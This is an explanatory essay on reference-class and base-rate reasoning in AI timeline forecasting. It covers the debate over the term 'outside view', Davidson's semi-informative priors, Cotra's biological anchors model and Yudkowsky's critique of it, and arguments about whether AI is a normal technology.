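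The first version gives a base rate of 10%, or about 12% by Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to the record. A listener can check the 40 attempts, look for missing ones, or argue that they aren't relevant because AI is too different from earlier machines.

The survey is useful only if the researchers in it are good at forecasting. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 80% is a share of people, not a probability. Each of those people could put the chance of success within ten years at 45% and still expect it to take longer. A listener who has already taken the survey into account should not change their mind again on hearing about it from someone else.

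The third version contains no information about research or AI. A person using the same rule a few decades ago would have doubted that a computer could ever hold a conversation. How strange an idea sounds depends heavily on how often people have heard it, so the estimate can change without any new evidence.

### Tetlock's advice and borrowed credibility

Kokotajlo also objected to a procedure he had often seen people use and had used himself. They would make one forecast by outside-view methods, another by inside-view methods if they felt expert enough, and average the two with weights chosen by intuition. He said this was neither Tetlock's advice nor what the tournaments had shown.

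A commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's summary of Tetlock recommended starting with the outside view and adjusting it with the inside view, which sounded much the same. Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, not just people who consider themselves experts. He also referred to the fuller procedure he had set out for AI Impacts, in which a superforecaster breaks the question into parts, looks for a reference class for each part, adjusts cautiously, looks for other perspectives, and repeats until it stops helping. Breaking up the question requires some understanding of how the event would come about, so forecasters use the inside view from the start.

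The commenter was partly right, because Tetlock does tell forecasters to merge the two views. Kokotajlo softened his criticism in replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. He tentatively ranked Tetlock's procedure first, the intuitive average second and intuition alone last. But he saw no evidence that sorting methods into "inside" and "outside" before averaging them worked better than sorting them another way. That objection is stronger, because the tournament researchers tested training in comparison classes but never tested Kokotajlo's two lists.

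Kokotajlo's most serious complaint was that people were wrongly crediting other methods with the good record of reference class forecasting. Besides the anti-weirdness heuristic, his main example was bias correction. People in his community tended to think that AI was important, and expecting it soon is one reason to think so. Some of them therefore moved their forecasts later to compensate and called this the outside view. Flyvbjerg's planners also correct for bias, but they base the size of the correction on overruns in past projects, whereas the AI forecasters chose it by intuition and did not look for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo thought their method might be valid, but the evidence from railways and student essays is not evidence for it.

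He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. He had slipped into the looser usage himself within two years of writing a long review of the superforecasting research. LessWrong's own wiki entry had given the original definition throughout, so the usage can't have changed just because people had no definition to look up.

Kokotajlo thought that every method on either list was sometimes appropriate, including the anti-weirdness heuristic, and wrote "I love reference classes!" He considered asking people to return to the original meaning of "outside view", but decided to offer replacement phrases instead. A forecaster could say "I'm deferring to the markets", "that was just a wild guess", or "my independent impression", which means what they would think if they deferred to nobody. An independent impression corresponds to the first of Gregory Lewis's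 two numbers, the one Lewis wanted people to publish.

### Would people just rename it?

Yudkowsky agreed that people misused the term but doubted that dropping it would help. In a comment, he predicted that they would start saying "reference class forecasting" and keep picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted, while claiming to do what superforecasters do. He repeated his old rule that the new case must be about as similar to the past cases as the past cases are to each other, and said that anything looser was only "analogy". Kokotajlo added analogy to his list of replacement terms, describing it as a reference class held to lower standards. He still thought the new wording would help, because listeners who hear "reference class" are more likely to ask which class the speaker means and why it is the best one.

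Another commenter thought that the cases Yudkowsky's rule separates differ only in degree. Someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from previous years still has to choose a reference class, which could be the last ten years, all the years since becoming an adult, or their whole life. That choice is much easier than choosing a reference class for AI.

### Patterns and mechanisms

When LessWrong users reviewed the best posts of 2021, the site member Alex Altair wrote a negative review of *Taboo "Outside View"*. He thought many of the listed uses were valid, and suspected that Kokotajlo had included some after hearing one person say them once. He said that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", but nobody concludes that we should drop those words. He saw a taboo as a way to help people remember why they had formed a concept, after which they could use the word again.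 In his experience, people who invoked the ban tended to make conversations worse. He would have preferred Kokotajlo to suggest only that people consider whether they could be more specific, and ask others what they meant.

Kokotajlo called the milder version sensible but stood by the stronger one. He said some people had told him the phrase "taboo outside view" helped their conversations, and he asked Altair for examples of the harm. He also suggested that a poll of the community would be the ideal way to find out whether people had applied the ban too zealously. Another reviewer had heard someone cite the post in person and said it "immediately improved the discussion". These are personal impressions, so they don't settle whether the ban did more good than harm.

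A third reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view made them sound better supported than they were, but kept using both terms. The reviewer used "outside" for methods of finding patterns and "inside" for methods of finding mechanisms, and thought it helped to know which kind of argument someone was making, as long as nobody assumed that the outside kind had scientific support. A commenter noted that Kahneman and his co-authors sometimes made the same contrast in their book *Noise*, calling the two "statistical thinking" and "causal thinking".

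That distinction is real, and it matters for AI, where much of the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether to trust a pattern after its causes change. But it doesn't match Kokotajlo's lists. Someone who adopts the opinion of a few trusted friends has not examined any mechanism, yet people call that an inside view. Foxy aggregation can combine patterns with causal models. Kahneman's alternative terms convey the distinction without the confusion. When a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that intellectuals were biased towards "causal/deductive reasoning", Kokotajlo agreed, but said he would not have agreed if the critic had written "inside view".

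The same critic gave the best example in defence of the broader term. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI might follow soon after computers matched the human brain. The critic checked who had formed this impression before. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared machines to insects decades earlier, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached roughly that level in the 1970s. If experts could see insect-level intelligence in such different machines, the comparison was weak evidence for a date. Another commenter thought Bostrom had probably been joking. The critic accepted that he might have been, and that more careful comparisons with insects would deserve more weight.

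This use of past cases worked well because the critic named the class and its members, which let someone else challenge one of them. The critic admitted that the term "outside view" was "far from necessary".

### The phrase in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong users ranked the post 16th of 149, with 238 people voting, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Writers were still linking to it years later, including in the December 2025 update to the forecasting model that Kokotajlo's own group publishes.

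In January 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited the proposal in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He was answering a blogger who had divided the case for human extinction by misaligned AI into five stages, with probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. The blogger had defended his doubts partly by taking "the outside view on each step". Harms objected that dividing the case into stages was itself a kind of inside view, and that nobody could then retreat to outside-view methods, "(whatever that means)", to fill in the numbers. To show the danger, he imagined someone giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years because 99% felt like a reasonable outside view. The chance of surviving all hundred would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, so this person would arrive at a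 63% chance of extinction without knowing anything about any particular year.

Harms was right about his own example, since 99% is not the base rate of anything. But his objection, taken as a general rule, conflicts with Tetlock's procedure, in which forecasters break up a question to find reference classes for the parts. The blogger had difficulty because several of his parts, such as whether people would shut down a dangerous AI after a near miss, have no close precedents. If he had written "I'm unsure about each step", readers would have seen that his numbers were intuitive guesses.

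Confusion over the term has continued. In mid-2026 a LessWrong writer argued against exchanging estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A reader complained that the post treated an outside view as an average of other people's opinions. He based his own outside view on reference classes, such as what happened when modern humans met Neanderthals and whether the first standing armies staged coups. The writer admitted being sloppy, but wanted people to keep the two separate so that they would not count the same opinions twice. *In partial defence of p(doom)* lists "outside-view cascades" among the bad effects of the p(doom) meme, apparently meaning that people copy one another's estimates.

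## Forecasts and arguments that rest on a reference class for AI

Kokotajlo had named Tom Davidson as someone who really used a reference class. Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk that wanted to know how soon to expect AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he tried to estimate this from reference classes and a few facts about research effort. His definition of AGI also required the software to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

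Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field at a meeting at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns how much labour and computing power researchers have used, and that they have not yet built AGI, but nothing about how their systems work. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. He meant the answer as a prior, a starting point for forecasters to adjust once they look at actual AI systems. Kahneman had recommended using base rates in the same way.

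### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson began with Laplace's rule, which gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success if all *n* previous attempts failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The rule amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

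Davidson counted 64 years of failure to build AGI up to 2020, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failure in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high. Under Laplace's rule, a person in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The answer also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last, which is an arbitrary choice. If each attempt lasts two years, the chance of success in the first ten years is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%.

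### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the forecaster choose four things: when to start counting failures, what counts as one attempt (a "trial"), the probability that the first trial succeeds, and how quickly failures should lower that probability. He called the last input the number of virtual successes, after Laplace's imaginary sunrise. If the first trial has a chance of 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the next trial has a chance of

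1/(*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

A large *v* means the forecaster was confident in the initial estimate and changes it slowly. Suppose the first trial had a 1/100 chance of success and 100 trials have failed. If *v* is 10, the chance falls only to 1/110, and if *v* is 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson found both changes unreasonable and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. When *v* is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials simplifies to *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

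Davidson's central estimate for the first trial was 1/300. With one trial a year since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. The 64 failures have little effect, since they only lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Without them the forecast would be 5.1%. The forecast is low mainly because of the first-trial probability, which he had to base on something other than those failures.

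He took it from four reference classes:

| Reference class | Implied chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
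| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson's list for the class of ambitious technologies had 11 achievements that had taken a median of 75 years. He lowered the estimate because the list contained only successes. For conjectures, he used AI Impacts' finding that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a further year of research. This class had the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI. He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and said that someone else's numbers could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more.

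### How far the forecast moves

Changing the start date while keeping the first-trial probability at 1/300 has a modest effect unless the date is very early. Counting from 2000, roughly when people could first afford as much computing power as a human brain has, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 1650, when philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to 0.22%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as 139 trials and the forecast rose to 3.1%.

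The type of trial matters more. Davidson's second version counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. American research overall had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930, while the number of AI papers had recently grown by about 11% a year. At those rates, a year of AI research has about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 years in a typical field and the next 16 as 40, so the chance by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

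In a third version, each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system counted as a trial. Computing was getting cheaper and budgets were growing, which meant there would be many trials before 2036. Davidson considered two possible budgets for the largest training run by that year, $100 million and $100 billion. Developers passed the lower figure by 2023. His central estimate was 15%, partly because he gave weight to a late start date and to comparisons with the computation in brains and evolution.

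| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine the versions, Davidson gave each a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35%). He chose the weights by intuition and expected others to get different answers.

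So Davidson still faced the reference class problem, but he turned it into a choice of inputs, which at least lets a critic change one and see how much it matters. His result is also a good answer to taw, who had used failed prophecies to put the chance of a technological new world near zero. In Davidson's framework, a probability far below 5% for AGI by 2036 mostly reflects a belief that AGI would take many centuries from the start, and the failures since 1956 are too few to justify that belief.

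### Objections to the framework

The most obvious objection is that the formula treats research like repeated rolls of a die and gives the first year the highest chance of success. AGI probably requires several advances, so success was less likely in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson agreed that the formula was unrealistic in this respect and tried models in which AGI requires several achievements, adjusted to keep the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because these models move probability from the early decades to later ones. They assume only that at least one achievement is missing. Someone who thinks many are missing would get a lower number, but would be using the kind of evidence Davidson had deliberately left out.

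A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, thought it made no sense to talk about a "first trial" and called the framework useless. Davidson's method partly answers this objection. He derived the first-trial probability from judgments about longer periods, such as a 25% chance of success within a century. Dividing that century into months instead of years gives nearly the same forecast, so the forecast doesn't depend on what happened in the first trial. However, the method still requires someone to estimate the chance of success over the longer period.

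The framework's most serious limitation, which Davidson himself named, is that it ignores how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were nowhere near as capable as people. By the end of 2026 the same omission made them too low. With 70 failures and ten years left, the calendar-year version gives 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%, down from 4.2%, even though AI had become far more capable. Davidson offered the framework only as a starting point, so this isn't a mistake in it. But a forecaster who used nothing else would have become more sceptical every year simply because AGI had not arrived.

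### Past predictions about AI

A common argument for discounting AGI forecasts uses past forecasts as the reference class: AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, so people should expect current predictions to be too optimistic as well. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who had by then moved to Open Philanthropy, checked whether the history supports this by reading histories of the field and tracing well-known predictions to their original sources.

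Some early predictions about AI were as bad as their reputation. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Other predictions were more qualified in context. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involved rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact.

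The most quotable prediction may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald, and claimed that a Stanford robot called Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

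Muehlhauser concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders. Experts were divided even during the first boom. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly thought it would take longer.

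This leaves far too little evidence of a pattern to support the argument. Researchers were badly wrong about human-level AI in one period, and many of them learned from it. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual predictions in one collection came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people interviewed by the same man in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups influence one another, so their forecasts contain far less information than the same number of independent ones. The history is a reason to be careful with confident dates, but forecasters can't use it to work out how many years to add.

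### Whether the present era is special

In his 2024 essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer argued that people should be very sceptical of any claim that they live at a turning point in history. He compared this mistake to the belief, which Copernicus overturned, that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. If humanity lasts 300,000 years, he wrote, a 100-year life covers 0.33% of that time, so it probably does not include the most important part. He named Yudkowsky, Hanson and Scott Alexander among those who ignored this.

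Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). He corrected the figure to 0.033%, but his main objection was that the calculation treats all centuries as equally eventful. That assumption works for asteroid strikes, which are spread evenly over time, but not for great playwrights, who should be more common when more people are alive, and about 7% of all people who have ever lived are alive now. How often new technologies appear and cause disasters depends on how fast technology is advancing, so people were more likely to invent a weapon that could end civilisation in the twentieth century than in any century of the Stone Age.

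Alexander therefore measured history by technological progress. From a quick look at productivity estimates, he guessed that about 15% of all proportional growth had happened during deBoer's lifetime. He defined a singularity as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, following Hanson's growth eras. Since there had been two of those, he doubled the 15% and got about a 30% chance of such a change in a given lifetime. Doubling slightly overstates the chance. If such changes occur independently, at an average of 0.3 per lifetime, the chance of at least one is 26%.

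In reply, deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, pointed out that growth had slowed since about 1970. An American from 1910 would be amazed by the plumbing, refrigerators, cars and antibiotics of 1960, while someone from 1960 would find most of the same things in the homes of 2010. He thought this undermined the idea of an exponential climb towards something godlike. But Alexander had used productivity figures to allow for the slowdown. The slowdown reduces the share of progress that falls within a modern lifetime, but nowhere near to 0.033%. deBoer also objected that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1860s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary, which is true, but they were right to think so.

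Alexander won the argument about which class to use, but his 30% depends on two past cases and a quick look at a chart. He didn't put much weight on it himself. He wrote that the prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but that a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should ignore that number. Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer later offered to bet Alexander that the economy would stay "normal" through February 2029.

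Counting different people can reverse deBoer's conclusion. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement of his work, argued that people who wonder when AI will arrive are most numerous just before it does. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of the event, so anyone asking the question should expect AI soon. deBoer counted everyone who will ever live, while the commenter counted only people interested in AI timelines. Both assumed they were typical members of their class, and the reasoning doesn't show which class is right.

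### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, and call it "normal" to distinguish it from a superintelligence that acts like a separate species. They forecast that its effects will arrive over decades, because people adopt powerful technologies slowly.

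Arvind Narayanan's favourite example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it, rearrange the building around an assembly line, and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects that companies will have to reorganise in a similar way before they get the full benefit of AI.

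Narayanan and Kapoor make better use of a reference class than someone who only says that AI is like electricity, because they explain why electricity was adopted slowly and say that the same causes apply to AI. A critic can then check whether those causes do apply. Yudkowsky had asked the founder of the "Snowshoes" company for this kind of reasoning. Identifying the causes also shows where the comparison could fail. Electric motors could not redesign the factories they powered, but sufficiently capable AI might do much of the reorganising itself.

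A critic who writes as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thought the two men were probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market would be unrecognisable by 2035. But the critic rejected their inference from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies", because a technology could spread slowly at first and still change human life more than any before it.

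Both men have kept their position while AI has improved. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who found it disappointing became interested in the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the following month, called this "strange", since a single product should not change anyone's view of the whole trajectory. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the continuity, such as AI that improves itself. He thought the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure themselves around AI, had hardly begun even in software engineering.

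He supported this with measurements of AI agents from three leading companies. Over about two years of releases, their accuracy had risen dramatically, but their reliability, which included giving consistent results and avoiding disastrous errors, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He also argued that self-improving AI would still have to wait for processes in the outside world, such as clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. Yet in an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan conceded that AI would do any task that people can specify precisely enough, leaving them the work that nobody can define in advance.

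The words "unless and until" limit what the comparison can prove, because people who expect an intelligence explosion are predicting that kind of break. The history of electricity is good evidence about how fast companies adopt a new tool, but it contains no information about how likely the tool is to start improving itself. Narayanan has to argue that point from causes, as he did with the clinical trials.

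### Extinction without a reference class

In July 2024, nine months before they compared AI to electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class could help estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They thought a government should not restrict what people do based on such an estimate unless someone could justify the estimate to a sceptic, and they considered three ways of doing so.

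One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that no reference class is perfect and that Tetlock had found useful ones even for events that seemed unique, such as Greece leaving the euro. But they thought extinction by AI was much less similar to any past event. Forecasters had used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent machine or to lose control of it.

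Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a large one will occur. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI development.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and the essay uses a thought experiment to show why a good record can't support it here. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is just as good, except that she never goes below 1%, even for events whose real chance is one in a million. The essay estimates that to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each, or a trillion with the Brier score. Those figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly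 a hundred thousand would be enough, but no one has a record that long either.

This is a strong argument against treating a superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk like an election forecast, but it is weaker as advice to governments, which have to act without a reliable number anyway. One reader pointed out that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgment about an unprecedented situation. They defended the asymmetry by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events can still be useful for policy.

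Narayanan and Kapoor started from the same premise as Yudkowsky, that nothing in the past is similar enough to AI to supply a base rate. Yudkowsky had put this to Hanson on the extropy-chat mailing list before either of them wrote for Overcoming Bias. He concluded that people had to reason about causes instead, and came to expect human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the causal arguments were speculation too, and concluded that governments should not restrict AI development because of them. The lack of a reference class doesn't favour either conclusion. Yudkowsky disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how far to trust an argument with no data behind it, and about what governments should do when nobody can supply a probability.

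Narayanan and Kapoor's own answer to the second question relies partly on past technologies, which they had said could offer qualitative insights but not a probability of extinction. They use electricity to support a general expectation of gradual change, not a precise forecast. Yudkowsky had made a similarly limited claim for his weak inside view.

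## The biological anchors forecast and Yudkowsky's attack on it

Davidson's framework ignored how close researchers were to AGI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had tried to estimate that distance a year earlier in a report posted on LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked when a developer would be able to afford enough computation to train a "transformative" AI. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She based her estimates of the computation needed on the human brain and on evolution, and called them biological anchors.

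### How the model works

Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOPs, or single steps of arithmetic) per second. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, explained that the middle of that range assumes the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing equals roughly one operation. Cotra guessed that human designs would be ten times less efficient than evolution's, so she estimated that human-level AI would need 10^16 operations per second.

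A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17 calculations per second. But training a neural network takes far more computation than running it, because developers adjust its parameters (the strengths of its connections) over a huge number of examples. Cotra assumed that her AI would have about 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. She estimated how much computation its training would take by extrapolating from the computation used to train existing networks of different sizes.

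The compute needed for training also depends on what Cotra called the horizon, how long an AI must act before it can learn whether it did well. For people, this might be a second when playing a slot machine or ten years when starting a company. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, each requiring roughly a thousand times as much compute as the one before.

She added three anchors that did not start from the size of a network:

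- A brain doing 10^15 operations per second through the 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence performs 10^24 in total. That is not much more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so Cotra raised the figure and gave this anchor little weight.
- Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Multiplying by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 operations per second for each gives 10^41 for the whole of evolution. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm, because the others hardly affect the total.
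- The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so perhaps an AI needs only that many parameters but a long horizon.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) quoted the costs Ajeya Cotra settled on and how far she expected better algorithms to reduce them.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training cost in 2020 (FLOP) | Time for algorithms to halve the cost | Largest saving by 2100 |
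|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

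Finally, she forecast what developers could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and she expected the price to halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, until it reached about 1% of a large country's output.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how these parts fit together. At 2020 prices, 3 × 10^34 FLOP would cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. By 2040, better algorithms would have cut the requirement a thousandfold and a dollar would buy 256 times as much computation, so the training run would cost about $1.2 trillion, but the largest budget would still be under $200 billion. By 2045, the price of computation would have halved twice more and the run would cost about $300 billion, which someone could probably afford. Cotra's full model, which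 combines all the anchors and gives each a wide range, put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an imaginary dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and a character called OpenPhil.

Yudkowsky began with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain, and strong AI to follow, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thought the date depended on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at that level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Yudkowsky thought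 Cotra was in much the same position, because a brain is evidence of how much computation evolution needed, and engineers work differently.

To show how little such comparisons prove, Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He said people see the absurdity because they know brains and chips use energy differently, and would see the same problem with computation if they knew how brains compute.

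Holden Karnofsky, who by then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered him the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky (2021) wrote that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and its power use were just approaching the brain's. Computation met both conditions. This is a good reply because Cotra, unlike Moravec, was not relying on the brain alone. By 2020 researchers had also measured how neural networks improve with more computation.

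Yudkowsky's second objection was that researchers would find a different method. They are always looking for ways to reach the next goal with less computing power, so he doubted that anyone would ever train a brain-sized network the way Cotra described. The OpenPhil character replies that the model already allows for better algorithms, and Yudkowsky tests that allowance against the past. If the computing power needed for a given result had halved every two or three years since 2006, it would have fallen about fiftyfold by 2021. Someone with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should then have been able to match any AI of 2021. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computing power would not have helped much.

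In the discussion that followed, which Alexander quoted at length, one commenter suggested that every algorithm improves with more computation only up to some limit, and that the main benefit of new algorithms is to raise the limit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Cotra and who expected AI to progress smoothly, gave figures for chess. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power if it had modern software, or for less than a thousandth of the winner's spending on computing if it had modern hardware. By that measure, hardware had mattered more. But no affordable amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015, so software had mattered far more for reaching that standard. No existing program has reached AGI, so the second comparison seems more relevant, and it favours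 Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky was less successful when he tried to say which way Cotra had erred. The OpenPhil character objected that Yudkowsky couldn't call an estimate worthless and also call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this, and separated his claim that the biological estimate gave almost no information about when AI would arrive from his claim that his own view of AI led him to expect it sooner.

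### Whether past failures are a reference class

Yudkowsky also argued from the record of similar forecasts. After discussing Moravec, he described Ray Kurzweil's 2001 calculation that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, and someone's estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used 10^43 operations. He reluctantly admitted that in 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. He then cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, and noted that in 2020 Cotra had arrived at about 2050.

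Karnofsky had a point when he objected that much of this amounted to "Look at the reference class you're in". The objection is more awkward for Yudkowsky because, in the dialogue, the character Humbali keeps calling each biological estimate a base rate, and Yudkowsky keeps telling him that the cases are not similar enough for that.

Yudkowsky answered that earlier failures justified only "defeasible skepticism" about a new forecast, and that they counted against Cotra because she had repeated the mistake behind them. This adds a causal explanation to the reference class, which makes it better than a bare list of failures because a critic can check whether the explanation fits the new case. But the class was small, and it included errors in both directions. Moravec and the young Yudkowsky had expected AI too early, while the 2006 estimate implied a date much too late. Alexander noticed that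 if Cotra was repeating Moravec's error, AI should arrive later than she predicted, whereas Yudkowsky was arguing that it would arrive sooner.

Platt's law was even weaker. Matthew Barnett, who later checked Yudkowsky's claims about Japan, fitted a line to a collection of past AI forecasts. It matched the law reasonably well only after he removed every prediction later than 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead. The law also doesn't show whether a forecast is too short or too long. If AGI arrives in 2030, a thirty-year forecast was too short in 1980, right in 2000 and too long in 2020. Karnofsky added that "a few decades" had been a reasonable answer for the past few decades, and that Moravec's guess looked impressive compared with the usual assumption that AI was nowhere close.

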